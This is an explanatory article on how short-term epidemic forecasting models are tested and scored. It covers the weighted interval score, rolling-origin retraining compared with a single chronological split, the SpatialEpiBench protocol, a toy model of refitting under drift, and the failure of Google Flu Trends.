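# Testing short-term epidemic forecasters: rolling-origin retraining compared with a single chronological split

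## What does a short-term epidemic forecast predict, and how is it scored?

A short-term epidemic forecast predicts how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die from an infectious disease over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan staff, beds and supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic and in recent influenza seasons, dozens of research groups produced them, using methods that range from simple regressions to neural networks. Anyone choosing among the methods needs to know how large each one's errors tend to be, and the measured errors depend partly on how the test was set up.

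The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes influenza forecasts for the whole country and for each state. On 11 November 2026, CDC forecast that hospitals would probably report between 8,300 and 34,400 new admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza in the week ending 28 November (*Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, 2026). The top of that range is about four times the bottom, although the week would end only 17 days after the forecast was issued. CDC used an ensemble, which is a single forecast made by combining many. That week, 36 modelling groups contributed 46 forecasts.

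### The data

Forecasters work from surveillance series, which are counts or rates of some sign of disease that a health authority collects for one place at regular intervals. These series rarely measure infection directly. In the United States, the longest-used influenza series is weekly influenza-like illness, which *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), a set of standard forecasting tests, describes as outpatient visits involving fever plus a cough or sore throat. This definition requires no laboratory test, so it includes other respiratory infections with the same symptoms. Daily counts of confirmed cases depend on tests, so they rise and fall with the availability of testing as well as with the disease. Hospital admissions are a closer measure of the demand on health services. CDC's long-running influenza forecasting exercise, FluSight, used influenza-like illness up to the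 2019–20 season and hospital admissions from 2021–22 (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*).

All of these series are noisy. Clinics close at weekends and laboratories send results in batches, so a daily series can jump on a Monday for reasons unrelated to transmission. Researchers usually smooth the series first. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) predicted a seven-day average of case rates. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) added daily COVID-19 counts into weekly totals for *IDOBE*, a collection of more than 10,000 past outbreaks for testing forecasters. Smoothing removes the weekday pattern, but it does not correct for a change in the case definition or a clinic that stops reporting.

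The numbers also arrive late and incomplete, and authorities often revise them after first publication. For the latest week of data used in the November 2026 forecast, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported, both nationally and in each of 30 states, including California, Texas and New York. The same admissions series has a gap from late April to the end of October 2024, when mandatory reporting paused. Shemetov and Weber (2025) write in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that the series begins only in 2020 and that their team excluded the first two seasons because the pandemic had distorted them, leaving effectively two seasons to learn from.

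### Target, origin and horizon

A forecast needs a target, which is the exact quantity, place and period it concerns, such as new influenza admissions in Ohio in a given week. The forecast origin is the date the forecast is made, and the forecast may use only information available by then. The horizon is the time between the origin and the period being predicted. If $x_t$ is the value observed at origin $t$, a forecast at horizon $h$ is a prediction of $x_{t+h}$.

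Short-term forecasts usually look up to about a month ahead. Lyu and colleagues test horizons of 1 to 4 weeks on weekly series and 1 to 28 days on daily ones. According to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, researchers generally accept that accuracy falls quickly beyond this range, partly because transmission is non-linear and partly because people change their behaviour.

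Because the newest data are always somewhat old, a forecast's horizon depends on the date from which it is counted. FluSight is a forecasting hub, a shared platform that collects forecasts from many teams on a fixed schedule and in one format, and scores them. Under the 2025–26 rules in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams submit on a Wednesday and count horizons from the following Saturday, which is horizon 0. The forecast of 11 November for the week ending 28 November therefore has horizon 2. But the last week with any data ended on 7 November, three weeks before the target. Lyu and colleagues count from the last observation, so in their notation the same forecast has horizon 3. An error reported at horizon 2 in one study may therefore be comparable to an error reported at horizon 3 in another.

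### Single numbers and quantiles

A point forecast is one number, such as 100 admissions. A hospital manager can't tell from it whether 150 would be a surprise, so hubs ask for quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the forecaster gives the outcome a 90% chance of being at or below; the 0.5 quantile is the median. Two quantiles whose levels add up to 1 bound a central interval, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound an 80% interval.

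The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the US platform on which much later practice is based, asked for 23 quantiles: the median and the ends of eleven intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain why this format is preferred in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Earlier influenza exercises had asked for a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, which works when the likely range is roughly known. In a new outbreak, nobody can choose sensible bins in advance because counts vary enormously between places and over time. A study that needs a single number from a quantile forecast can use the median, as Adiga and colleagues do.

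### Error, and error against a baseline

For point forecasts the commonest summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE). If $N$ forecasts miss their outcomes by $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_N$, then

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_N^2}{N}}.$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units as the data. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. For example, four forecasts that are off by 10, 10, 10 and 50 admissions have a mean absolute error of 20 but an RMSE of about 26.5. A few weeks of explosive growth, or a few populous states, can therefore largely determine a study's RMSE.

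An RMSE of 26.5 would be excellent for a state with thousands of weekly admissions but useless for one with thirty. Evaluators therefore usually divide a model's RMSE by that of a simple forecast for the same targets. In epidemic work, the simple forecast is most often the persistence baseline, which predicts that the last observed value will continue. If a model's RMSE is 80 and the baseline's is 100, the model's relative RMSE is 0.8. A value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. Lyu and colleagues also report a win rate, the share of individual predictions that are closer to the truth than the last observed value is. A model can have a high win rate and still have a relative RMSE above 1 if it beats the baseline by a little in most weeks and loses by a lot in a few.

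Hubs need a persistence baseline with quantiles, which they build from past changes. The median is the last observed value. The spread comes from the week-to-week differences seen so far, each included with both a plus and a minus sign so that the baseline favors neither increases nor decreases. The distribution is cut off at zero because counts can't be negative. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, describes this baseline as the one used across CDC's influenza and COVID-19 hubs.

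A persistence forecast should be easy to beat in the middle of a steep rise, but it is harder to beat over a whole season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the hub's baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. How many models beat a baseline depends heavily on which baseline is used. *Mind the Baseline* rescored hub forecasts against ten different baselines, and the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%. The EPIFORGE guidelines, published as *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, ask authors to make a comparison and to justify the one they choose.

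### The weighted interval score

RMSE ignores the intervals. To score a whole quantile forecast, hubs use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher and colleagues proposed for this purpose. It starts from the score of a single interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of the central interval that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha=0.2$ for an 80% interval. For a forecast $F$ and an outcome $y$, the interval score is

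$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(F,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above it, in proportion to the distance. The WIS combines the scores of $K$ intervals with the absolute error of the median $m$:

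$$\mathrm{WIS}(F,y)=\frac{1}{K+1/2}\left(w_0\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right),\qquad w_0=\frac12,\quad w_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}.$$

Lower is better. The weights look arbitrary until one multiplies them out. The penalty factor $2/\alpha_k$ times the weight $\alpha_k/2$ is exactly 1, so inside the sum every missed interval adds the plain distance by which it missed. Width costs much less, at 10% of its size for an 80% interval and 1% for a 98% interval. (The formula printed in *IDOBE* applies the weight to the width alone and leaves the penalties unweighted, which gives different numbers.)

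Take a forecast with a median of 100 admissions and an 80% interval from 70 to 140, and let the outcome be 150. The interval is 70 wide and the outcome lies 10 above its upper end, so the interval score is $70+10\times10=170$. The median is off by 50. With this one interval, $K=1$, and the WIS is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\times50+0.1\times170}{1.5}=\frac{25+17}{1.5}=28.$$

Changing the interval while keeping the median at 100 shows what the score rewards.

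| 80% interval | WIS if the outcome is 150 | WIS if the outcome is 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 44.7 | 3.0 |
| 70 to 140 | 28.0 | 6.3 |
| 50 to 200 | 26.7 | 11.7 |

A narrow interval scores best when the outcome lands near the median and badly when it does not. The weighted interval score (WIS) is "proper", meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting quantiles other than the ones they believe. If a forecast has no spread, the WIS equals the absolute error, which is 50 in this example. Studies can therefore compare point forecasts and quantile forecasts on one scale, though a method that gives no intervals usually scores worse.

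The WIS is in the units of the data, so it has the same problem as RMSE when targets differ in size. Relative WIS addresses this by dividing a forecast's WIS by the WIS of a baseline. Suppose the last observed value was 90, and the persistence baseline had an 80% interval from 60 to 120. Its WIS for the outcome of 150 is 44, so the relative WIS of the first forecast is 28/44, or about 0.64. Real comparisons divide mean WIS over many forecasts, because a forecaster can score well in a single week by luck.

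Published figures for relative WIS are calculated in different ways. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) simply divides a forecast's WIS by that of a forecast with no trend. In hubs, teams may skip weeks or places, and a team that skipped the hardest weeks would look better than it was. Hubs therefore compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, explains that a model's relative skill is then the geometric mean of its score ratios against all the others. Dividing this by the baseline's relative skill sets the baseline at 1.

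Scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate a mean over all horizons, so Bracher and colleagues suggest looking at each horizon separately. Many studies also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a given interval. Coverage of an 80% interval should be near 80%, but it is easy to achieve adequate coverage with intervals too wide to be useful, so coverage can supplement the WIS but not replace it.

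### Which weeks to test on

All these scores assume that the model did not learn from the outcomes it is tested on. In many areas of machine learning, researchers shuffle the data and set a random portion aside for testing. This is unsafe for a surveillance series, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and the model can learn from weeks on both sides of the one it has to predict. If admissions in successive weeks are 100, 150, 225 and 340, and the 225 is drawn at random for the test, a model trained on the 150 and the 340 only has to estimate a value between them. A real forecaster who has seen admissions only up to the 150 does not know whether the outbreak is about to double or to peak. The model can also see the test value itself during training. Most models take a run of recent weeks as input, so the training example that has 340 as its answer may well include the 225 among its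 inputs. Researchers call it information leakage when a test uses information that a forecaster could not have had at the origin. Adiga and colleagues do shuffle when they train their neural networks, but they shuffle entire outbreaks, so that no outbreak is split between training and testing.

Within one continuous series, it is safest to keep the weeks in order and test on later ones. For a single split, the researcher divides the series once into training, validation and test periods, fits the model once, and scores its forecasts on the test period. For a rolling-origin test with retraining, the researcher repeatedly moves the forecast origin forward, refits the model along the way, and scores a forecast from each origin.

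## How does a rolling test with retraining differ from one fixed split?

In both designs, the model learns from examples cut out of the series. Each example pairs an input of $L$ consecutive observations (the lookback window) with a target, the value $h$ steps after the last of them (the horizon). If the input ends at date $s$, it is $x_{s-L+1},\dots,x_s$ and the target is $x_{s+h}$. On a weekly series with $L=12$ and $h=4$, the input is twelve consecutive weeks of values and the target is the value four weeks after the last of them. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions for the training examples are close to the targets.

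### The steps of each design

For a single split, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Cut the series at two dates into a training period, a validation period and a test period, for example 60%, 20% and 20% of the weeks.
2. Fit the model on pairs from the training period. Repeat this with different hyperparameters, which are settings that fitting does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network.
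3. Keep the version with the lowest error on the validation period.
4. Forecast the test period with that version, without changing its parameters.
5. Average the errors.

For a rolling-origin test with retraining, the steps are:

1. Choose a first origin that has enough data before it to fit the model.
2. Build training pairs from the data available at that origin, and set some of the newest aside for validation if the model needs it.
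3. Fit the model from scratch.
4. Make a forecast from the origin and store it.
5. Move the origin forward. If a refit is due, discard the old parameters and fit again; if not, keep them and give the model the newest lookback window as input.
6. Continue until the series contains no further targets, then score all the stored forecasts together.

A single split measures the error of one fitted model, while a rolling test with retraining averages the errors of what may be dozens of fitted models, each with different parameters. The rolling test therefore measures the error of the fitting routine. An agency that refits its model every month uses such a routine, so the rolling result is closer to the error it will see in practice.

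### Which examples a fit may use

At origin $t$, the fit may include a training pair only if its target date is no later than the origin. For a pair with inputs ending at $s$ and a horizon of $h$, this means $s+h\le t$. If the origin is week 100 and the horizon is 4 weeks, the newest pair that qualifies has inputs ending in week 96 and the value for week 100 as its target. A pair with inputs ending in week 98 does not qualify, even though all its inputs lie in the past, because its target is the value for week 102, which has not been observed yet.

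Code that selects training pairs by input date includes targets from after the forecast origin without raising an error. At worst, with an origin at week 100 and a four-week horizon, it trains the model on the pair with inputs ending in week 100 and a target in week 104, which is the forecast the test will score. The same problem can occur at the boundaries of a single split. If training ends with week 312, pairs with inputs ending in weeks 309 to 312 have targets in the validation period and must stay out of training. Because health data arrive late, a strict test also excludes targets from before the origin that the health authority published only after it.

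Future data can also leak into a test after the model is fitted. Some models forecast week 104 by chaining one-week forecasts. They predict week 101, use that prediction as an input for week 102, and so on. If the test code puts the observed value for week 101 into the chain, the forecast for week 104 is no longer a four-week forecast.

### How the origin and the training window move

*Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) gives a small example with a series of 25 observations and forecasts one, two and three steps ahead. The eight origins run from observation 15 to observation 22, and each has forecasts at all three horizons. Starting at observation 17 and keeping eight origins gives every fit two more observations, but the series ends too early to score some of the longer forecasts. This leaves eight forecasts at one step, seven at two steps and six at three. The average error at three steps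 therefore uses fewer forecasts than the average at one step, so a single large miss changes it more.

The step size is the number of observations between one origin and the next, which is 1 in this example. As the origin moves, the training window can either expand or slide. An expanding window contains every observation up to the origin, so the first fit uses observations 1 to 15, the next uses 1 to 16, and the last uses 1 to 22. A sliding window of 15 observations contains 1 to 15, then 2 to 16, and finally 8 to 22. An expanding window uses all the past data, which helps when the series is short, and it keeps rare events, such as an unusually severe season, in the training data. A sliding window drops old data, which helps if testing rules or the circulating virus were different when they were collected.

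The refit interval is the number of new observations between one fit and the next, and it is chosen separately from the step size. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, varied the refit interval on data from retail sales, finance and other fields. For the daily series, the test lasted 364 days and the origin moved one day at a time. The refit interval ranged from 7 to 364 days, and at 364 days the models were not retrained during the test. Because the origins and step size stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from the refitting schedule.

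Even a test that refits at every origin may leave part of the model unchanged. Hyndsight's *Variations on rolling forecasts* gives code for forecasting a monthly series. An automatic search chooses the form of the model once, from data up to the end of 1989, and the code re-estimates only the coefficients at each later origin. In a variation, the search runs again at every origin, so the form can change too. A description of a rolling test therefore needs to specify whether the researcher renews only the input at each origin, the parameters too, or also the hyperparameters and model form.

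### Where the terms come from

Economists were using several of these designs by the 1990s. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-based tests of predictive ability*, described three schemes for making a series of $P$ predictions when the first of them has $R$ observations available for estimation. In a linear model $y_s=X_s'\beta+u_s$, the least-squares estimate at origin $t$ is

$$\hat\beta_t=\left(\sum_{s=a}^{b}X_sX_s'\right)^{-1}\sum_{s=a}^{b}X_s y_s,$$

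and the schemes differ only in the first and last observations, $a$ and $b$.

| Scheme | Observations used, $a$ to $b$ | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $1$ to $t$ | Retraining on an expanding window |
| Rolling | $t-R+1$ to $t$ | Retraining on a sliding window |
| Fixed | $1$ to $R$ | Frozen model |

The word "rolling" still causes confusion because in older econometric usage it describes a training window that slides forward, while in "rolling-origin test" it describes the forecast date, which moves forward whether the training window slides, expands or stays fixed.

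West and McCracken also showed that the choice matters even if the process behind the data never changes. Under the fixed scheme, the estimation error from fitting a limited sample enters all $P$ predictions, so averaging over more predictions does not remove it. When testing whether a linear model's predictions are too high or too low on average, the variance of the average error under this scheme is $1+P/R$ times the value from the standard formula, where $R$ is the number of training observations. It is therefore twice that value when $P=R$. Under the recursive scheme, the standard formula is correct. Their result assumes a stable process, but in an epidemic the process also drifts, which gives a frozen model another source of error.

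In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), Tashman pointed out that nobody had formally analysed how to run out-of-sample tests, which made studies hard to replicate or compare. The paper distinguishes fixed from rolling origins, and "updating" a model with new data from "recalibrating" its coefficients. For individual series, it recommends rolling origins, recalibration and more than one test period.

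Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), described the single split, which reserves the end of each series for testing, as usual practice in traditional forecasting and noted that it does not make full use of the data. The early weeks are used only for fitting and the last weeks only for testing. In a rolling test with retraining, a week can be a test target first and a training example later, once the origin has passed it.

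### A single split can still score many origins

A single split can produce forecasts from more than one date. A model with fixed parameters can still receive new observations as input, so the researcher can move the forecast origin through the test period without refitting the model. If the model instead predicts the whole test period at once, all the forecasts come from one date.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, ran a test of this kind on electricity and retail data. One of their datasets contains hourly electricity prices in five markets from 2013 to 2016. They fitted a neural network on prices up to early December 2015, used the rest of that month for validation, and made a 24-hour forecast for each day of 2016, which gives 366 origins from one split. At each origin, the model received the latest 720 hours of prices. By the end of 2016 it was still receiving prices from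 the previous day, but its newest training data were almost thirteen months old.

Zhang and colleagues call these "rolling-origin tasks". The term is accurate, but readers need a description of the refitting schedule to know whether the model was ever refitted. The distinction between frozen and refitted models is also not always clear. One of the pretrained models they tested runs a small regression on its input window each time it makes a forecast, while the weights of its neural network stay fixed.

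New input helps a frozen model only through the relationships it has already learned. Suppose a model trained on earlier influenza seasons has learned that a rise from 100 to 150 admissions is usually followed by about 200 a week later. If a faster-spreading strain arrives, the model's input will show the steeper rise, but its parameters will still reflect the older seasons. It may therefore predict too few admissions week after week until somebody refits it.

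Four choices define a test: the number of origins, the refitting schedule, the version of the data, and whether the forecast comes before the outcome. The most common combinations give five designs.

| Design | Origins scored | Refitting during the test | Data available to the model | Outcome at the time of forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One origin | One | None | Usually finalised data | Already known |
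| Frozen model, many origins | Many | None | Usually finalised data, with new input at each origin | Already known |
| Retraining on finalised data | Many | On a schedule | Finalised data for dates up to the origin | Already known |
| Retraining on data vintages | Many | On a schedule | The data exactly as they stood at each origin | Already known |
| Prospective test | One for each submission date | Each team decides | Whatever is available on the day | Not yet known |

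Finalised data include late reports and corrections that arrived after the origin, so a test that stops at the right date can still give the model better data than any forecaster had at the time. Using data vintages removes this advantage, but the researcher still knows how the epidemic went. Someone who remembers an unusually early peak may unintentionally favour a model that copes well with early peaks, and only a prospective test rules this out.

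Economists call a test on past data "pseudo-out-of-sample" because the outcomes already exist, even though the model has not used them. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) objects to relying on such tests to choose between models. He argues that full-sample methods are simpler and more compelling for that purpose, and that a widely used statistical test of predictive accuracy was meant to compare forecasts rather than models. The objection is strongest for small statistical models. A large neural network can fit its training data closely and still predict badly, so researchers who use them have more reason to hold data back.

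### The SpatialEpiBench protocol

SpatialEpiBench is a recent example of retraining on finalised data. Lyu and colleagues designed it for models that forecast many regions at once and can use data from neighbouring regions. Studies of such models often rely on a single split. The protocol applies the same schedule to every method:

1. Start at the earliest origin with enough history and take the latest 100 observations.
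2. Divide them in date order, with the first 80% for training and the last 20% for validation.
3. In this first window only, search a grid of hyperparameters and keep the best combination for the rest of the test.
4. Fit the model from scratch. Each input covers the latest 12 observations in every region, and the model predicts the value at horizon $h$ directly, without chaining shorter forecasts.
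5. Score forecasts from the next 8 origins, with new input at each origin but the same parameters.
6. Move forward by 8 observations, take the latest 100 again, and refit from scratch with the hyperparameters from step 3.

The model therefore stays fixed within each block of eight origins. The persistence baseline has no parameters to fit, so it never goes out of date.

The protocol counts observations rather than calendar time, so it treats weekly and daily series quite differently. For a weekly series, 100 observations cover just under two years and the model goes eight weeks between fits. For a daily series, they cover little more than three months and the model goes eight days. A model of daily COVID-19 admissions can never train on the same season a year earlier. Longer horizons also leave fewer training pairs, because each target lies further from its input. A window of 100 daily observations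 contains 88 pairs at a horizon of 1 day but only 61 at 28 days, including those for validation. (On five of the datasets, Lyu and colleagues also tried a window of 200.)

Choosing the hyperparameters in the first window prevents later data from influencing them, but it also fixes them for the rest of the test. For US COVID-19 cases, the first hundred days of a series that begins in 2020 determine the hyperparameters for forecasts up to 2022. A model could do badly late in the test because its hyperparameters suited the first months of the pandemic, even though its parameters had been refitted to recent data.

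Anything else that a model takes from the data also needs a cut-off date. EARTH, one of the tested models, uses a table of how similar the epidemic curves of each pair of regions are. Lyu and colleagues computed this table once, before the rolling test started, so it is free of leakage only if it leaves out everything after the first origin. They also used the full series to mark when each region had an outbreak, but this is harmless because the models never receive the marks, which are used only to group the forecasts for scoring.

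The test is retrospective, although the paper describes the forecasts as "evaluated prospectively" as observations accrue. Its abstract uses the word "retrospective", and its discussion acknowledges that the data are "finalized snapshots". One of the series counts deaths from pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 by week of death. Death certificates take time to arrive, so a forecaster working at the time would have had incomplete counts for the latest weeks, whereas the model in the benchmark receives the later, fuller counts.

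### Both designs on the same 520 weeks

The example below shows how much the two designs can differ, using 520 weeks of data (about ten years), a lookback window of 12 weeks and a horizon of 4 weeks. Its numbers follow from the designs alone and are not results from any study.

With a 60/20/20 split, weeks 1 to 312 are for training, weeks 313 to 416 for validation and weeks 417 to 520 for testing. The researcher fits the model once. The first test origin is week 416, and the last is week 516, whose target is week 520. Moving the origin one week at a time gives 101 origins. The newest training data come from week 312, so they are 104 weeks old at the first origin and 204 weeks old at the last.

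Under the SpatialEpiBench protocol, the first origin is week 100 and the last is again week 516, which makes 417 origins. Refitting every 8 weeks requires 53 fits, the last of which is used for only one origin. Each 100-week window contains $100-12-4+1=85$ pairs. The first fit uses weeks 1 to 80 for training and weeks 81 to 100 for validation. The newest training data are therefore 20 weeks old at week 100 and 27 weeks old at week 107, just before the next refit.

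| | Single split | Rolling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Origins scored | 101 | 417 |
| Fits | 1 | 53 |
| Pairs per fit, including validation | 401 | 85 |
| Pairs that determine the parameters | 297 | About 65 |
| Age of the newest training data at the origins | 104 to 204 weeks | 20 to 27 weeks |
| Age of the newest data used to choose hyperparameters | 0 to 100 weeks | 0 to 416 weeks |

At every test origin, the parameters from the single split are between two and four years out of date. Much of this gap is the validation period, which lies between training and testing. A researcher could shorten it by choosing the hyperparameters as before and then refitting on the training and validation periods together. The newest training data would then be 0 to 100 weeks old. Zhang and colleagues chose not to do this in their electricity test, but their validation period was only 28 days, so they had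 much less to gain.

The rolling protocol is at a disadvantage in some rows. Its fits use far fewer training pairs, which could hurt a neural network with many parameters. The sliding window causes this shortage, not retraining itself. With an expanding window, the last fit would have 501 pairs, including those for validation. The rolling protocol's hyperparameters also become much older than the single split's, because nobody retunes them after week 100.

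The two designs also score different weeks. The single split covers targets only in the last two years, while the rolling protocol covers targets from week 104 onwards. If a model's average error is lower in the rolling test, retraining may have helped, or the earlier seasons may have been easier to predict. To separate these explanations, the researcher can score both versions on the same 101 origins, from week 416 to week 516. Refitting every 8 weeks from week 416 would take 13 fits. Both versions would also need the same hyperparameters and the same rule for choosing the training window, so that they differ only in refitting.

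## What does refitting the model gain, and what does it cost?

Refitting replaces relations learned from old data with ones learned from newer data, which helps if those relations have changed since the last fit. It takes computing time and, if the fit uses only recent data, leaves the model fewer examples to learn from.

### Why fitted relations go out of date

A model's parameters summarise how past values led to later ones, for example how often a 50% rise in weekly admissions continued into the next week. In an epidemic, this relationship keeps changing. People who have recovered are immune for a time, so the same rise ends sooner where many people have had the disease. A new variant may spread faster or evade immunity. People reduce their contacts when an outbreak frightens them and resume them later. When home tests replace laboratory tests, fewer infections appear in the case counts.

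The rules for counting cases also change. *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China* reports that a 2017 plan revised the work of China's influenza clinics and laboratories, and that later guidelines, notably those of 2020, let doctors confirm cases with more kinds of rapid test. Both changes probably raised the number of recorded cases even where transmission stayed the same. A model fitted to data from before and after such a change learns an increase in influenza that is partly due to more testing.

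In *Some models are useful, but when?*, Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2024) use "concept drift" to mean a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome. They note that it can be gradual or sudden, which makes it hard to measure without plenty of new data.

### How long a window, and how often a refit?

A toy model shows the opposing effects of drift and noise. Suppose a forecast depends on one parameter $\theta_t$, such as the current weekly growth rate. At each step, the parameter changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$. Each observation equals the parameter plus independent noise with variance $s^2$. The researcher fits the model by averaging the latest $m$ observations.

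The noise contributes $s^2/m$ to the expected squared error of this average, so a longer window reduces it. But the older observations describe an older parameter. The movement that took place $i$ steps ago separates $m-i$ of the observations from the present, so it enters the error with weight $(m-i)/m$. Adding up the squared weights gives

$$q\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(\frac{m-i}{m}\right)^2=q\,\frac{(m-1)(2m-1)}{6m}\approx\frac{qm}{3}.$$

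The total error at the time of the fit is therefore about

$$E(m)=\frac{s^2}{m}+\frac{qm}{3},$$

which is lowest at $m=\sqrt{3s^2/q}$. After the fit, the parameter keeps moving while the estimate stays where it is, so every further step adds $q$ to the error.

With $s^2=1$ and $q=0.01$, the best window is about 17 observations and its error is about 0.115. If the researcher then freezes the model and scores it at 100 successive origins, the age of the fit rises from 0 to 99 steps. The average age is 49.5 steps, which adds 0.495 to the average error. Refitting every 8 steps reduces the average age to 3.5 steps and the added error to 0.035.

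| Window | Refits | Error at the fit | Average added by staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Every step | 0.115 | 0 | 0.115 |
| 17 | Every 8 steps | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.150 |
| 17 | None in 100 steps | 0.115 | 0.495 | 0.610 |
| 100 | Every 8 steps | 0.343 | 0.035 | 0.378 |
| 100 | None in 100 steps | 0.343 | 0.495 | 0.838 |

Refitting every 8 steps removes 93% of the staleness, so refitting at every step would improve forecasts little further. Once refits are that frequent, window length matters more. Using 100 observations instead of 17 worsens forecasts by 0.228, over six times the remaining staleness.

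These are errors in the parameter. The error in forecasting the next observation also includes that observation's noise, which refitting cannot remove. The squared forecast error is about 1.62 for the frozen model with the 17-observation window and 1.16 with refits every 8 steps. Refitting therefore reduces the RMSE by only 15%, from 1.27 to 1.08, although it reduces the parameter error by three quarters.

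The toy model leaves out two features of real epidemics, sudden change and seasonality. If a new testing rule shifts the parameter overnight, then 8 steps later a 17-observation average still contains 9 observations from before the change, so just over half of the error remains, compared with all of it for a frozen model. As for seasonality, a model can't learn what usually happens in January from a window that contains no January, however fast other relations drift.

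It also has only one series. If many regions share a parameter and have independent noise, averaging across them reduces the noise without using older data, so the best window is shorter. McDonald and colleagues fitted each model to all their US hospital regions together, which is one reason they could work with 21 days of data. But pooled data still become outdated if a new variant changes the relation everywhere at once.

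### Google Flu Trends

The best-known example of an outdated disease model is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the current level of influenza-like illness one to two weeks before CDC published its own figure. Such an estimate of the present is called a nowcast. A nowcasting model can become outdated in the same way as a forecasting model, because both rely on a relationship fitted to past data.

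Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. Olson, Konty and colleagues describe how it worked in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013). Google compared the 50 million most common US searches with CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 search terms that followed them most closely. A linear regression then converted the combined share of these searches into a percentage of doctor visits. The model missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, estimating a peak of 1.5% when CDC recorded 2.7%. In September 2009 Google replaced it with a version fitted to data that included the first 20 weeks of the pandemic.

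Olson and colleagues compared how well each version fit the data used to build it with how well it fit in later use. They measured fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in CDC's figures that the estimates account for. Nationally, $R^2$ fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the first version and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the second. In New York, it fell from 0.89 to 0.03 for the first version but rose from 0.51 to 0.77 for the second. They suggest that search behaviour had changed, and that later epidemics differed in season, place and the ages of the people affected.

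The largest error came in the winter of 2012–13. For the week starting 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56%, while CDC's figure was 4.52%. The worst national error in all earlier seasons was 1.13 percentage points. The national $R^2$ within the 2012–13 season was still 0.90 because the estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times, so the correlation alone did not show that they were far too high.

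Google has given conflicting accounts of how often it refitted the model. Stefansen (2014) writes in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that it was "retrained just once per year". Copeland, Romano and colleagues write in *Google Disease Trends*, an earlier account, that they had not updated it annually because the 2009 version had performed well. The earlier account is more specific and agrees with outside descriptions of a single revision in 2009. If it is right, the model failed when its newest training data were more than three years old.

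Copeland and colleagues attributed the overestimate to news coverage, which led people who were worried but not ill to search for influenza. Their software removed sudden spikes in searches, but it was built for spikes lasting a few days, and this surge lasted all season. They also published retrospective estimates from several alternatives for five weeks from 23 December 2012. One was the same model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012, and comparing it with the original comes close to isolating the effect of refitting.

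| Model | Estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 | Mean absolute error over the five weeks, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 10.56% | 4.6 |
| Same model, retrained | 8.21% | 2.4 |
| Elastic net | 5.82% | 1.1 |

Retraining would have removed about half of the error. The elastic net, a regression that gives each search term its own coefficient and shrinks the less useful ones, would have removed half of the remaining error. The test covered only five weeks, and Google chose the alternatives after seeing the failure. Still, the figures suggest that an outdated fit was only part of the problem. Refitting on data up to 2012 could not have prepared the model for a surge of anxious searching in 2013.

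### What the later models changed besides refitting

Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, built a replacement that is refit each week on CDC data ending two weeks earlier, the newest available at the time. It uses 100 search terms, each with its own coefficient, and estimates the coefficients with the lasso, a method that sets many of them to zero.

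In the second wave of the 2009 pandemic, the refitted model's RMSE was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for Google Flu Trends. In 2012–13 it was 0.9, compared with 2.2. The gap was much smaller in the quieter period between them, when the errors were 0.2 and 0.3. Refitting thus seems to have helped most when influenza or people's searches were unusual. The refitted model also overestimated the 2012–13 peak, at 7.7% against CDC's 6.1%, but refitting corrected its coefficients two weeks later, once CDC's data had shown the error.

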